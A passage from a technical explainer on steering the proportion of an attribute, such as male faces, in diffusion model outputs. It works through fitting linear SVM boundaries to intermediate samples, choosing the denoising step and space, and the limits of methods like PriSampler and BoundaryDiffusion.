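# Controlling the share of an attribute in diffusion model output with linear decision boundaries

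## What the method does and what it builds on

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates new data, most often images, by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. It learns the proportions of its training examples along with their content. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, which introduced the design known as DDPM, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) acknowledged that generative models reflect the biases of their training data. If a company trains such a model on photographs of faces, 30% of them male, roughly 30% of the generated faces will also be male. Suppose the company wants half of them to be male instead.

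The company could collect a balanced training set and retrain the model, but training takes a lot of computing. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, cited 150 to 1,000 days on a V100 graphics processor for the most powerful diffusion models of that time. Another method takes less computing and leaves the network unchanged. The company interrupts generation partway, moves the half-finished image in a direction that corresponds to "male" or "not male", and lets the model finish. Hu and Pang, in *PriSampler* (2023), tried this on a DDPM whose training set had 30% male faces. The model produced 28.0% male faces without the intervention and 50.4% with it. With another generation procedure, which adds no new noise during generation, the share rose from 25.0% to 50.0%.

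The attribute is the property at issue, here "male", and the share is the fraction of samples that have it. The training data fix the real share (30%), and the owner picks the target share, written γ (50%). *PriSampler* gives two reasons for an owner to want γ to differ from the real share. The first is secrecy, because the make-up of a training set can be sensitive. An outsider who counts attributes in the output, the simplest form of property inference, then gets γ instead of the real share. The second is balance, because a generator that produces far fewer women than men, or the reverse, passes that imbalance on to whatever people build from its output.

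### Adding noise and taking it away

Training begins by spoiling good images. For a clean sample x_0 and a step number t between 1 and T, the noisy version is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t) · ε

where ε is random Gaussian noise of the same size as the image and ᾱ_t is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as t grows. Each step s adds noise of variance β_s, and ᾱ_t is the product of the factors (1−β_s) up to step t. Ho and colleagues used T = 1,000 steps and let β rise evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. On that schedule the weight √ᾱ_t on the original image works out at about 0.95 at t = 100, 0.28 at t = 500 and 0.006 at t = 1,000, where practically nothing but noise remains. (Notation varies. Some papers, *PriSampler* among them, write α_t for ᾱ_t. Neither symbol has anything to do with the plain α that measures the strength of a push.)

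The network receives x_t and t and learns to predict the noise ε. Write its prediction as ε_θ. Rearranging the formula then gives an estimate of the clean image:

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1−ᾱ_t) · ε_θ) / √ᾱ_t

From nearly pure noise this estimate is crude, so a sampler (the procedure that generates an image) does not jump straight to it. It starts from noise x_T, takes a small step to x_{T−1}, asks the network for a new prediction, and goes on down to x_0. The partly denoised images on the way are the intermediate samples. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, put a whole family of samplers into one update rule:

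x_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} · x̂_0 + √(1−ᾱ_{t−1}−σ_t²) · ε_θ + σ_t · z

The first term moves the sample toward the estimated clean image, and the second puts back the amount of predicted noise that belongs at step t−1. The third adds fresh random noise z, scaled by σ_t. A particular positive value of σ_t gives the DDPM sampler, which is stochastic, so two runs from the same x_T end in different images. With σ_t = 0, the third term disappears and the sampler is deterministic, so x_T fully determines the finished image. This deterministic version is called DDIM, after the paper's title. Many papers use a single parameter η to choose between the two, with 0 for deterministic and 1 for fully stochastic. Both versions use the same trained network, so switching between them requires no retraining.

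Song and colleagues also showed that a sampler can skip most of the steps, which made generation 10 to 50 times faster. An owner who wants to intervene at, say, t = 500 needs a shortened schedule that includes that step.

Ho and colleagues examined how much an intermediate sample determines the finished one under a stochastic sampler. They froze x_t for a face and ran the remaining steps several times, and the resulting faces shared high-level attributes. Freezing a late sample (small t) preserved everything but fine detail, while freezing an early one (large t) preserved only large-scale features. The method relies on this because if a noisy intermediate sample already carries information about whether the finished face will be male, a classifier can detect that information and shifting the sample can change it.

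### A boundary and a direction

A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate of a point x by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and predicts "has the attribute" if the sum, w·x + b, is positive. The points where the sum is zero form the boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in more.

Many hyperplanes may separate the same two groups. All the work on this method uses a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that picks the hyperplane with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest points on either side. If the groups overlap and no hyperplane separates them, the SVM allows some points inside the margin or on the wrong side, but adds a penalty for each that grows with its distance from its own group's edge of the margin.

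In a two-dimensional example, one training point without the attribute is at (0, 0) and one with it is at (6, 8), ten units away. The line with the widest margin is the perpendicular bisector of the segment between them, 3x + 4y − 25 = 0, so w = (3, 4), ‖w‖ = 5 and b = −25. Dividing w by its length gives the unit normal vector n = (0.6, 0.8), which points toward the side with the attribute. A point's signed distance from the boundary is (w·x + b)/‖w‖, which is −5 for the first training point and +5 for the second.

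A new point at (2, 1) has a signed distance of (6 + 4 − 25)/5 = −3, so the classifier puts it on the side without the attribute. Adding α·n with push strength α = 4 moves the point across the boundary to (2 + 2.4, 1 + 3.2) = (4.4, 4.2), where its signed distance is (13.2 + 16.8 − 25)/5 = +1. Each unit of α adds one unit of signed distance, and moving along n is the shortest way to reach the boundary. Subtracting α·n moves a point in the opposite direction.

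All of this stays the same when the point is an image, except the number of coordinates. A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels has 196,608 coordinates, and so does every intermediate sample during generation. Some intuitions from the plane fail in that many dimensions. A sample of pure noise lies about 443 units from the origin (the square root of the dimension), but its position along any single direction n is typically within a unit or two of zero. Almost all noise samples therefore lie very close to any given hyperplane through the origin.

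The two papers from which the method takes its geometry, both discussed below, omit the constant b and write the "distance" as n·x alone. This amounts to a hyperplane through the origin, which cuts a cloud of Gaussian noise into equal halves. The omission is harmless when the aim is to make one face look more or less male, but a boundary meant to separate 30% of the samples from the other 70% will generally lie off-centre.

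### Three things called a latent space

Papers on editing generated images speak constantly of "the latent space" of a model, and with diffusion models the phrase has three meanings.

"Latent space" can mean the space of intermediate samples x_t. *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) uses the term this way and edits images by moving x_t at chosen steps. Each step has its own space, with as many dimensions as the image. *PriSampler* draws its boundary in this kind of space.

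A second meaning is h-space. Many diffusion models use a U-Net, a network that passes an image through layers of shrinking resolution and then expands it again. H-space consists of the outputs of the narrowest layer, and was named by Kwon, Jeong and Uh in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space* (2022). *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas et al., 2023) includes the outputs from all the denoising steps. For a typical 256 × 256 model, the layer outputs 8 × 8 × 512 = 32,768 numbers at each step, a sixth of the size of x_t. A push in h-space changes the network's prediction, and therefore the next sample, but not the current x_t. Kwon and colleagues call their procedure asymmetric because they use the altered prediction only in the x̂_0 term of the update rule and keep the original prediction in the ε_θ term. *GeoNaviDiff*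 (2026) builds on the same procedure.

Latent diffusion models, the family that includes Stable Diffusion, work on compressed images, which is what "latent" refers to. Rombach and colleagues first train an autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses an image x into a smaller array z and a decoder network turns z back into an image. All the noising and denoising then happens on z. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, a 256 × 256 image becomes a 32 × 32 grid, and only the finished grid goes through the decoder.

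A latent diffusion model has all three, since its intermediate samples are noisy versions of z and the U-Net that denoises them has its own h-space. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) steers the h-space of a latent diffusion model to give images the style of a particular painter.

### From editing one face to setting a share

The geometry comes from work on generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of generator that turns a random vector z, often of 512 numbers, into an image in a single pass. In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) assumed that for every yes-or-no attribute, a hyperplane in the space of these vectors separates faces that have the attribute from faces that lack it. They fitted linear SVMs for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses, found that the assumption held well enough to be useful, and edited faces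 by replacing z with z + αn. Their method, InterFaceGAN, required no change to the GAN and included a correction for attributes that tend to occur together, such as old age and eyeglasses.

It was not obvious that this would carry over to diffusion models. A GAN has one input space, whereas a diffusion model with 1,000 steps has 1,000 spaces of intermediate samples, and researchers at first believed that these held little usable meaning. Some editing methods therefore retrained the whole model for each new attribute. Kwon and colleagues kept the model fixed but trained a small extra network to find the right shift in h-space.

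Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023) returned to the simpler approach with BoundaryDiffusion, presented in *Boundary Guided Learning-Free Semantic Control with Diffusion Models*. The method fits a linear SVM to the intermediate samples at one well-chosen step and moves a sample relative to the boundary once, at that step. In their main experiments, they also moved it in h-space at the same time. They use the deterministic sampler until the edit and the stochastic one afterwards, because they found that fresh noise repairs some of the damage an edit does. The starting point can be new random noise or a real photograph, which they first convert into noise by running the deterministic sampler backwards.

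BoundaryDiffusion is a tool for editing individual images. Its user wants a particular change, such as making a face smile, and judges the result by eye. *PriSampler*, first posted in June 2023, also takes its geometry from InterFaceGAN, but applies it to a whole batch of samples to control the share of an attribute. An owner who can choose which side of the boundary each sample falls on can also choose how many fall there. This requires more reliability than editing does, because an editor can discard a failed edit and try again with a stronger push, while every failed push in a batch of 50,000 shifts the share.

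The whole procedure, for one attribute, runs as follows.

1. Fit the boundary. Collect intermediate samples x_t for which the finished sample's label is known (male or not male), and train a linear SVM to predict the label from x_t. This yields w and b, and from them the normal vector n.
2. Choose the denoising step t, and decide whether to work on x_t or in h-space. The boundary has to separate the two groups well at that step, and enough denoising has to remain for the model to turn a pushed sample into a convincing image.
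3. Push. Start each new sample from random noise, denoise it down to step t, move it along n toward the attribute's side or against n toward the other, and let the sampler finish.
4. Set the share. Decide what fraction of the batch to push to each side so that the finished samples have the attribute in proportion γ. Some pushed samples end up on the wrong side anyway, so this fraction need not equal γ.
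5. Check the result. Count the attribute in the finished samples, and measure whether the pushing has made them worse, for images usually with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a set of generated images with a set of reference images and is lower when the two sets are more alike.

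## Fitting the boundary

To fit a boundary for "male", the owner needs many intermediate samples x_t, each labeled with what it will turn into. An ordinary image classifier does poorly on a half-noised face, so *PriSampler* takes each label from the finished image.

1. Draw noise x_T and run the sampler. Save the intermediate sample at the chosen step t, then carry on to x_0.
2. Run an attribute classifier on x_0 to get a score for "male".
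3. Turn the score into a label y, +1 for male and −1 for not male, and pair it with the saved x_t.
4. Repeat for many samples, and train a linear SVM on the pairs.

The SVM picks the w and b that minimise

½‖w‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − y_i(w·x_i + b))

where the sum runs over the training pairs. The first term favours a wide margin, the second adds up the penalties, and the constant C sets how much the penalties count.

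The attribute classifier in *PriSampler* is a ResNet-50, a standard image network. Hu and Pang trained it on photographs from CelebA, a dataset of 202,599 celebrity faces, and kept those photographs out of the diffusion model's training set. The same batch of generated samples can be used for any number of attributes, since only the labels change. With tabular data, the label is already a column of the finished row, so step 2 is unnecessary. Hu and Pang do not report the number of pairs they used or the SVM's accuracy, so readers can judge their boundaries only by the shares that the pushes produced.

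### Starting from photographs

Zhu and colleagues start from real photographs that already have attribute labels, so they don't need the attribute classifier. They run the deterministic sampler backwards from each photograph to step t and train the SVM on the resulting x_t. They found that about 100 images were enough, and training the SVM took about one second on a single graphics card. The editing methods they compared against, which train a network, took about 30 minutes per attribute. Where no labelled photographs exist, they use images generated from a text prompt with Stable Diffusion.

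Inverted photographs are a less natural training set for an owner who wants to control newly generated samples. With a 64 × 64 face model, Zhu and colleagues found that intermediate samples at t = 500 were on average about 108 units from the origin if they started from fresh noise and about 87 if they started from inverted photographs. A boundary fitted to one group may therefore be in the wrong place for the other, even if its direction is right for both. Zhu and colleagues applied their smile boundary to newly generated faces and showed example images, but gave no success rate.

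Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeds to Semantics*, give a reason to invert labelled images instead of adding noise to them with the training formula, even though adding noise takes less computation. They trained classifiers to predict whether the face in the final image smiles, some on intermediate samples from a deterministic sampler and some on clean images with the same amount of noise added. The classifiers did up to 14.4 percentage points better on the sampler's intermediate samples.

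### Fresh noise makes labels unreliable

With a deterministic sampler, x_t fixes x_0, so each x_t has one correct label (errors by the attribute classifier aside). With a stochastic sampler, noise added after x_t can change the outcome. Suppose 70% of the possible continuations of some x_t end in a male face. The owner runs only one of them, so there is a 30% chance of recording the less likely label.

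The fresh noise in a stochastic sampler limits how accurate the classifier can be. If p is the probability that a given x_t ends up male, no classifier can be right about it more often than the larger of p and 1 − p. If every x_t had an 80% chance of one label and a 20% chance of the other, the best possible accuracy would be 80%, even if a hyperplane perfectly separated those likely to end up male from those likely to end up female. Low accuracy under a stochastic sampler can therefore mean either that no good hyperplane exists or that the outcome still depends too much on noise added after step t. A model owner who has to use such a sampler could finish each saved x_t several times and take the majority label, though this requires more computation. *PriSampler* uses the same procedure with both kinds of sampler, but with the stochastic one Hu and Pang had to adjust the step and the push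 strength from model to model, which they attribute to the fresh noise.

A deterministic sampler removes this ceiling. Chen and colleagues point out that, in information-theoretic terms, the pure noise at t = T contains as much information about the label as the finished image does. The label may still be hard for a classifier to learn from the noise. They trained a ResNet-18 for each of seven CelebA attributes, with 8,000 examples of each answer, and tested it on held-out samples. It beat chance even on the initial noise. But a ResNet-18 can learn curved boundaries, so this result does not show that a linear one would be enough.

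### One hyperplane per attribute

An SVM returns a hyperplane even when no hyperplane separates the samples that have the attribute from those that don't. Shen and colleagues assumed that one does. They also expected the attribute score to rise in proportion to the distance from the hyperplane, so that moving a sample twice as far would change its score twice as much.

To test the first assumption, they generated 500,000 faces with a GAN and scored each with a ResNet-50. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and trained an SVM on 14,000 of them. They tested it on the other 6,000, then on the remaining 480,000 faces.

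| Accuracy of the SVM | Pose | Smile | Age | Gender | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 confidently scored faces | 100.0% | 96.9% | 97.9% | 98.7% | 95.6% |
| 480,000 remaining faces | 90.3% | 78.5% | 75.3% | 84.2% | 80.1% |

Like the 480,000, an owner's batch includes borderline cases, so the second row is the better estimate of how often a boundary misclassifies a sample before any push.

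The hyperplane may not cause the whole drop. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) suggest in *InterFaceGAN*, a longer version of the work, that the attribute classifier mislabels ambiguous faces, such as middle-aged ones when the attribute is age. They also tested StyleGAN, a GAN that first converts its input noise into a second set of numbers and builds the image from those. Hyperplanes separated the attributes much better in the space of these numbers than in the noise space. How well a hyperplane works therefore depends on the space as well as the attribute, which is one reason to consider h-space.

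Diffusion models show a similar difference between clear and borderline cases. Chen and colleagues sorted finished images by how confidently a classifier labelled them, and found that those labelled with high confidence were much easier to predict from their initial noise. They add that the labels of low-confidence images are also the least certain.

Training only on extreme cases can make the constant b wrong for ordinary ones. Shen and colleagues found that the fitted b was small and that including it barely changed the direction of their boundaries. But training on equal numbers of very male and very female faces places the boundary about midway between the two extremes, and the line between ordinary men and women may lie elsewhere. The owner can keep n and reset b using a random batch of labelled samples. If 28% of them are male, the owner sets b so that 28% fall on the positive side.

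### Why training accuracy proves nothing

Three points in a plane, not all on one line, can be labelled with two labels in eight ways, and a straight line can separate the two groups in every case. This is not always possible with four points. For example, no straight line can separate the groups if the points are the corners of a square, with one label on one pair of opposite corners and the second label on the other pair.

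In d dimensions, a hyperplane can separate up to d + 1 points under any labelling, provided the points are in general position (no three on a line, for example). Giving every point its exact label means solving one equation per point, w·x_i + b = y_i, and w and b together contain d + 1 unknowns. For 100 intermediate samples of 256 × 256 colour images, there are 100 equations and 196,609 unknowns, so an SVM could separate the 100 faces perfectly even if their labels had nothing to do with the images.

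H-space, with 32,768 dimensions, has the same problem, as do the 64 × 64 images in *PriSampler*, with 12,288. Shen and colleagues largely avoided it in their GAN experiment by training on 14,000 points in only 512 dimensions.

Zhu and colleagues describe their SVM as fitting hyperplanes that already exist in the model. A perfect fit to 100 training images is no evidence for that. Accuracy on images held out from training is, and they report it in an appendix for boundaries fitted with 100 images:

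| Test accuracy | Smile | Eyeglasses | Age | Moustache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate samples x_t | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| h-space | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

The size of the test set and the proportion of positives in it are unreported. The missing proportion matters most for the highest figures. Fewer than about 10% of CelebA faces wear eyeglasses, according to *PriSampler*, so on a random selection of those faces, a rule that always answered "no eyeglasses" would score above 0.9. A score of 0.95 could therefore be impressive or nearly worthless. The smile figures are better evidence, because close to half of CelebA faces smile and a constant answer would score about 0.5.

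An SVM can classify held-out points well even when its normal vector is far from the true direction. Suppose that two equally large groups lie 14 units apart along one direction, and that every coordinate has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. When there are far fewer training points than dimensions, the SVM's normal vector is close to the difference between the two group averages. With N training points in d dimensions, the noise in that difference has a length of about 2√(d/N), which is 89 units for N = 100 and d = 196,608. The estimated direction is then about 81 degrees away from the true one. It still classifies about 86% of new points correctly because the groups are so far apart, but a step along it moves a point only about 16% as far in the true direction. With 10,000 training points, this percentage rises to about 84%.

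Real intermediate samples are less tidy than this example, but the owner can test for the problem by fitting the boundary on two separate sets of samples and comparing the normal vectors. In the example, their cosine (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) would be about 0.02 with 100 points in each set and about 0.71 with 10,000. The owner can also shuffle the labels and train again. Held-out accuracy should then fall to chance, and if it does not, something is wrong with the test. Chen and colleagues used shuffled labels to rule out memorisation by their classifiers.

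### Wrong labels and rare attributes

Attribute classifiers make mistakes even on real photographs. The classifier that Chen and colleagues used to label finished faces was 87% to 98% accurate on CelebA test images, depending on the attribute. When there are more dimensions than training points, the SVM can fit every label, including the wrong ones, so the fit doesn't reveal the errors.

Random labeling mistakes do limited damage. If 10% of the labels in each of two equally large groups are wrong, the difference between the group averages shrinks to 80% of its true size but keeps its direction, and about 56% more samples make up for the loss. Systematic mistakes tilt the boundary, and adding samples does not correct the tilt. For example, a classifier that mislabels short-haired women as men adds short hair to the "male" direction. If the owner later counts men with the same classifier, as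 *PriSampler* does, the error will not show up in the count.

Shen and colleagues kept only the images with the highest and lowest scores, which removes most of the doubtful labels. This discards 96% of their images for each attribute, and it can produce many wrong labels when an attribute is rare. Their positives were the 10,000 highest-scoring images out of 500,000, or the top 2%. If only 1% of the faces had the attribute, at least half of those positives would lack it.

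Rarity is also a problem without this selection. At a share of 5%, 100 generated samples contain about five positives, and collecting 1,000 positives takes about 20,000 samples. Shen and colleagues generated half a million faces partly to find enough with eyeglasses. Generating that many samples takes more compute with a diffusion model than with a GAN, because each sample requires many passes through the network. Labelled photographs help because the owner can select as many positives as the dataset holds.

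### Correlated traits and shortcuts

The SVM uses whatever distinguishes the two groups. If men in the generated samples wear eyeglasses more often than women, eyeglasses help predict "male", so the normal vector will point partly toward eyeglasses.

Shen and colleagues measured this overlap as the cosine between pairs of normal vectors. It was 0.52 for gender and eyeglasses, 0.49 for age and gender, and 0.38 for age and eyeglasses, while the normal vectors for pose and smile were nearly perpendicular to all the others. Moving a face 4 units toward "male" therefore also moved it about 2.1 units toward "eyeglasses". The same pairs of attributes had similar correlations in the generated faces (0.47, 0.42 and 0.35), and the pattern in the training photographs was nearly the same. Raising the share of men this way may therefore add more eyeglasses to the output than the extra men account for.

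Two attributes can be entangled even when the cosine between their normal vectors is small. In StyleGAN's second space, the normal vectors for age and eyeglasses were almost perpendicular, yet making a face older still added glasses because the age direction itself included them. A more direct test is to move samples along one normal vector and score the results for every attribute. When Shen and colleagues did this for their first GAN, adding eyeglasses made faces look much older, but ageing the faces barely affected eyeglasses.

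One remedy is to choose training samples before fitting so that eyeglasses are equally common among the men and the women. Another is to make the normal vectors perpendicular after fitting, as the section on setting the share explains. In *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021) tried four ways of computing an attribute direction in Glow, a different kind of generator whose latent space has as many dimensions as the image. They used the difference between the group averages, the normal vector of a linear classifier, and two methods that allow for correlated attributes.

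Garibi, Kamenetsky and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models*, compared the SVM direction with the difference of averages on the numbers an encoder produces to describe a person's face to an image generator. The SVM direction worked better for subtle changes such as rosy cheeks, and the difference of averages for large ones such as baldness or a beard. They suggest that the SVM may rely on a few highly predictive coordinates, which is enough for classification but fails for large moves along its direction. Their evidence is a visual comparison in a different space from x_t. Still, changing a face from female to male is a large edit, so the difference of averages is worth trying, and it takes almost no computation.

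### Transformers and flow-matching models

The separability figures above come from GANs and U-Net diffusion models. Evidence about linear structure is less direct for the many newer image generators that replace the U-Net with a transformer or use flow matching, which trains a network to predict the velocity that carries noise toward data.

In *ConceptAttention*, Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025) found that linear projections of the attention layers' outputs in diffusion transformers such as Flux show where in an image a concept named in text appears, more sharply than the commonly used cross-attention maps do. This suggests linear structure inside the network, but locating a concept within one image is a different task from sorting whole samples by attribute. *Unfolding Generative Flows with Koopman Operators* (2025) computes directions for attributes such as smiling in a flow-matching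 model trained on faces. Each direction is the difference between the averages of groups labeled by CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The paper tests whether moving along a direction produces a good edit, which does not measure how cleanly a hyperplane divides the samples.

In *Self-Attention Decomposition for Training Free Diffusion Editing*, Anand, Vali and colleagues (2025) derive directions from the weights of a U-Net's attention layers, without using samples. They object that directions found from sampled images are tied to those samples. This is a mild drawback for setting a share, because the owner applies the boundary to samples from the same model. Directions derived from weights are unlabeled, so someone has to inspect the edits to find the one for age. The paper leaves the extension to transformers for future work. The owner of a transformer or flow-matching model can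 run the SVM procedure unchanged, but should measure held-out accuracy on that model before relying on the boundary.

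## Choosing the denoising step and the space

An owner can fit a boundary at any denoising step, so they must choose the step at which to push samples. Near t = T, noise hides the attribute, so the boundary classifies samples poorly. The attribute is clear near t = 0, but few denoising steps remain to turn a pushed sample back into a convincing image.

### The trade-off in a toy model

Suppose the finished samples form two equally large groups whose centres lie Δ apart along the normal vector n, with a standard deviation of 1 around each centre. The noising formula multiplies a clean sample by √ᾱ_t and adds noise of variance 1 − ᾱ_t. At step t the centres are therefore only √ᾱ_t · Δ apart, while the variance within each group is still ᾱ_t + (1 − ᾱ_t) = 1.

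The best classifier cuts halfway between the centres. It misjudges a sample only if the sample has strayed more than √ᾱ_t · Δ/2 from its own centre toward the other one, so its accuracy is

Φ(√ᾱ_t · Δ/2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For Δ = 4 this gives 97.7% on clean samples, 92.1% at ᾱ_t = 0.5 and 73.6% at ᾱ_t = 0.1. Under a stochastic sampler, pushes run into the same limit. If the owner moves a sample exactly to the centre of the male group, the chance that it finishes in that group is 1/(1 + e^(−ᾱ_t·Δ²/2)), which is 98% at ᾱ_t = 0.5 but only 69% at ᾱ_t = 0.1.

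Pushing later can also leave more unwanted change in the finished image. An estimated normal vector is never exactly right, so a push also moves the sample in directions unrelated to the attribute. Suppose real images have a standard deviation of only s = 0.1 along one of these directions, and the push moves the sample one unit along it. With a perfect network and many small steps, the deterministic sampler leaves s/√(ᾱ_t·s² + 1 − ᾱ_t) of that unit in the finished image. The stochastic sampler leaves √ᾱ_t·s²/(ᾱ_t·s² + 1 − ᾱ_t) on average. The steps in the table are approximate and assume the schedule of Ho and colleagues.

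| ᾱ_t | Step t | Best accuracy (Δ = 4) | Stray unit left, deterministic | Stray unit left, stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 475 | 73.6% | 0.11 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 260 | 92.1% | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 97.1% | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 30 | 97.7% | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 97.7% | 1 | 1 |

Moving the push from t = 475 to t = 260 raises accuracy by almost 19 points and adds little damage. Pushing later than t = 100 improves accuracy hardly any further, and the damage grows quickly. The stochastic column also shows why adding fresh noise after a push helps.

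Denoising after the push repairs only changes that make the image look unreal. In a direction where real images vary as much as the noise does (s = 1), the deterministic sampler keeps all of a one-unit stray shift, and the stochastic sampler keeps √ᾱ_t of it. If the push adds eyeglasses along with maleness, the face is still plausible, so denoising does not tend to remove them.

The accuracy column applies only to stochastic samplers. In the toy model, a deterministic sampler keeps samples in order along n, so the side of the midpoint where a sample finishes can be predicted with certainty even from pure noise. Real images have thousands of dimensions, and the set of noise vectors that end in male faces may not have a flat edge. Early steps can therefore still be bad for a deterministic sampler, because a hyperplane fits that edge poorly even though the noise determines the final image.

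### The mixing step

Zhu and colleagues propose finding the step automatically from the samples' "radius", the square root of their mean squared distance from the origin. For new samples from a 64 × 64 face model, the radius stays near 110.8 from t = 1,000 to t = 800, then shrinks increasingly fast. It drops by 0.75 between t = 700 and 600, by 1.98 between 600 and 500, by 4.63 between 500 and 400, and by 8.58 after that. They choose the earliest step at which the radius changes by about 4 per hundred steps, which is t = 500 here, and call it the mixing step. The deterministic sampler gives nearly the same figures.

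The name comes from the theory of Markov chains, where the mixing time is the number of steps a random process needs to get close to its final distribution, which for a diffusion model is pure noise. The proof starts from a bound on the distance between two distributions and arrives, by an approximation, at a bound of 4 on the length of a sample. Zhu and colleagues then interpret this as a change in radius, without deriving one from the other. The 100-step interval doesn't appear in the proof either, although a 200-step interval would give roughly twice the change. They themselves call the formulation "not absolutely thorough and complete".

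The usual definition of mixing gives a very different answer, about t = 950 for a typical 64 × 64 face. Under that definition, a chain is mixed once the total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event) falls to 1/4. At t = 500, a noisy face is still easy to tell from pure noise, which is necessary for a boundary to work there.

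What the radius measures follows from the noising formula. If m is the mean squared pixel value of the clean images, with pixels scaled from −1 to 1, and d is the number of coordinates, then

r_t = √(d · (1 − ᾱ_t · (1 − m)))

Setting m = 0.32 reproduces the measurements almost exactly:

| Step t | Measured radius | Radius from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | 110.58 | 110.59 |
| 600 | 109.83 | 109.87 |
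| 500 | 107.85 | 107.85 |
| 400 | 103.22 | 103.24 |
| 300 | 94.64 | 94.74 |

The radius thus depends on the noise schedule, the number of pixels and their average squared value, but not on the attribute being controlled, such as gender, smiles or glasses. The mixing step would therefore be the same for two attributes that emerge at quite different times, and also for an attribute that no hyperplane can separate.

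The formula also implies that a fixed threshold does not suit every resolution. Because r_t grows with √d, its changes should be four times as large in a 256 × 256 model as in a 64 × 64 model, and the measurements support this. The radius of a 256 × 256 face model falls by 7.61 between t = 600 and 500, and by 15.78 between t = 500 and 400. A fixed threshold of 4 therefore puts the larger model's mixing step at about t = 600, while a threshold scaled to the number of pixels moves it back to about 500.

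Even so, t = 500 may be a good choice. Zhu and colleagues obtained good edits there, and they note that earlier editing papers had settled on similar steps by trial and error. But their ablations vary the space and the strength of the push while keeping the step fixed, so they do not show that the mixing step works better than nearby steps.

### Where experiments put the best step

Hu and Pang pushed samples at different points of a 1,000-step stochastic run, using a DDPM trained on 1,000 faces, 30% of them male, and aiming for a male share of 50%. Pushes in the later part of the run came closer to the target and gave a lower FID than earlier pushes. They recommend late-middle steps to balance the share, the FID and how meaningful the images look.

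The paper numbers the denoising steps in two directions. In its description of the method, t = 0 is the finished image, but in the step experiment 0 is pure noise and 999 is a realistic image. Its list of settings gives step 699 for the DDPM and its continuous-time relative, VPSDE, without stating the direction. This almost certainly counts from the noise, which puts the push near t = 300, a late-middle step that matches the paper's recommendation. At that step the weight on the original image is 0.63 and the best accuracy in the toy model is 90%. Counted from the image, 699 would be an early step with a weight of 0.08 and an accuracy of 57%. Anyone who copies 699 into a program that counts down from noise at 1,000 will therefore push too early.

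For SMLD and VESDE, two models that add noise without scaling down the image's pixel values, the listed values of 500 and 549 convert to about t = 500 and t = 450. These aren't directly comparable with DDPM steps, because the noise follows a different schedule. With the deterministic sampler, Hu and Pang applied the push at step 6 of a run with 40 network evaluations. Each step takes three evaluations, so the run has about 13 steps and the push came roughly halfway through, whichever end they counted from.

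The experiment covers one model, one attribute and one sampler. Hu and Pang do not report whether they retuned the push strength at each step. In the toy model, the groups are 7.5 times as far apart at t = 300 as at t = 700, so a push sized for t = 300 would overshoot badly at t = 700. Some of the poor results at early steps may therefore come from pushing too hard.

In *Spectral Guidance for Flexible and Efficient Control of Diffusion Models*, Moreira, Marques and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for an earlier window. For each step, they score every feature of a clean image from 0 to 1 by how predictable it remains from the noisy version, where 1 means the feature survives the noise intact and 0 means the noise has erased it. To find the features that survive best, they train a small network on pairs of noisy copies of the same image so that its outputs agree within each pair. A weighted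 sum of those outputs estimates any attribute of the finished image, and at each step the sampler nudges x_t in the direction that raises the estimate.

Nearly all the values are close to 1 at small t and close to 0 at large t. The transition comes near t = 700 for CelebA-HQ, a set of high-resolution celebrity faces, and near t = 400 for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of animals and vehicles. Moreira and colleagues then restricted the guidance to a window of 200 steps and slid it along the run. Guidance worked best when the window lay over the transition.

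Image size probably accounts for part of the gap between t = 700 for these faces and t = 300 in *PriSampler*, which used 64 × 64 images. If a face grows from 64 to 256 pixels on a side, every distance between clean images grows fourfold, but the noise along any one direction stays the same. In the toy model, Δ rises from 4 to 16 and the spread of each group from 1 to 4. The best accuracy on clean samples is still 97.7%, but accuracy now reaches 92.1% at ᾱ_t = 0.06, near t = 530, while with the smaller images it did not reach that level until t = 260. The methods also differ, since Spectral Guidance corrects the sample at every step in the window and so can start from a weak signal, while a boundary push happens once.

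Spectral Guidance controls attributes much better than earlier methods that need no classifier trained on noisy images. When the targets were a given gender and age on CelebA-HQ, 91.5% of its images had both, against 75.2% for the best of the six alternatives that Moreira and colleagues tested. Its images matched real ones slightly less well than unguided images did. Training the extra network took about 10 hours on a graphics processor, and each denoising step then took 21.7 milliseconds instead of 19.2. Moreira and colleagues tested only models that work directly on pixels.

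An owner can test steps directly instead of relying on someone else's step number. Every run passes through all the steps, so one batch of finished, labelled samples supplies training pairs for every step the owner saves. Fitting boundaries at, say, ten steps and comparing their held-out accuracy for the attribute takes little compute. The owner can then push a small trial batch at each of the two or three most promising steps, retuning the strength each time, and keep the step that reaches the target share with the least damage.

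### Pushing in h-space

The choice of space affects both how well the boundary sorts samples and how much a push achieves. The case for h-space begins with an obstacle that Kwon and colleagues ran into. Suppose someone tries to steer generation by adding a shift Δε to the network's noise prediction. The prediction enters the deterministic update twice, once in the estimate of the clean image and once in the noise that the sampler puts back, and with opposite signs. Together the two changes move the next sample by

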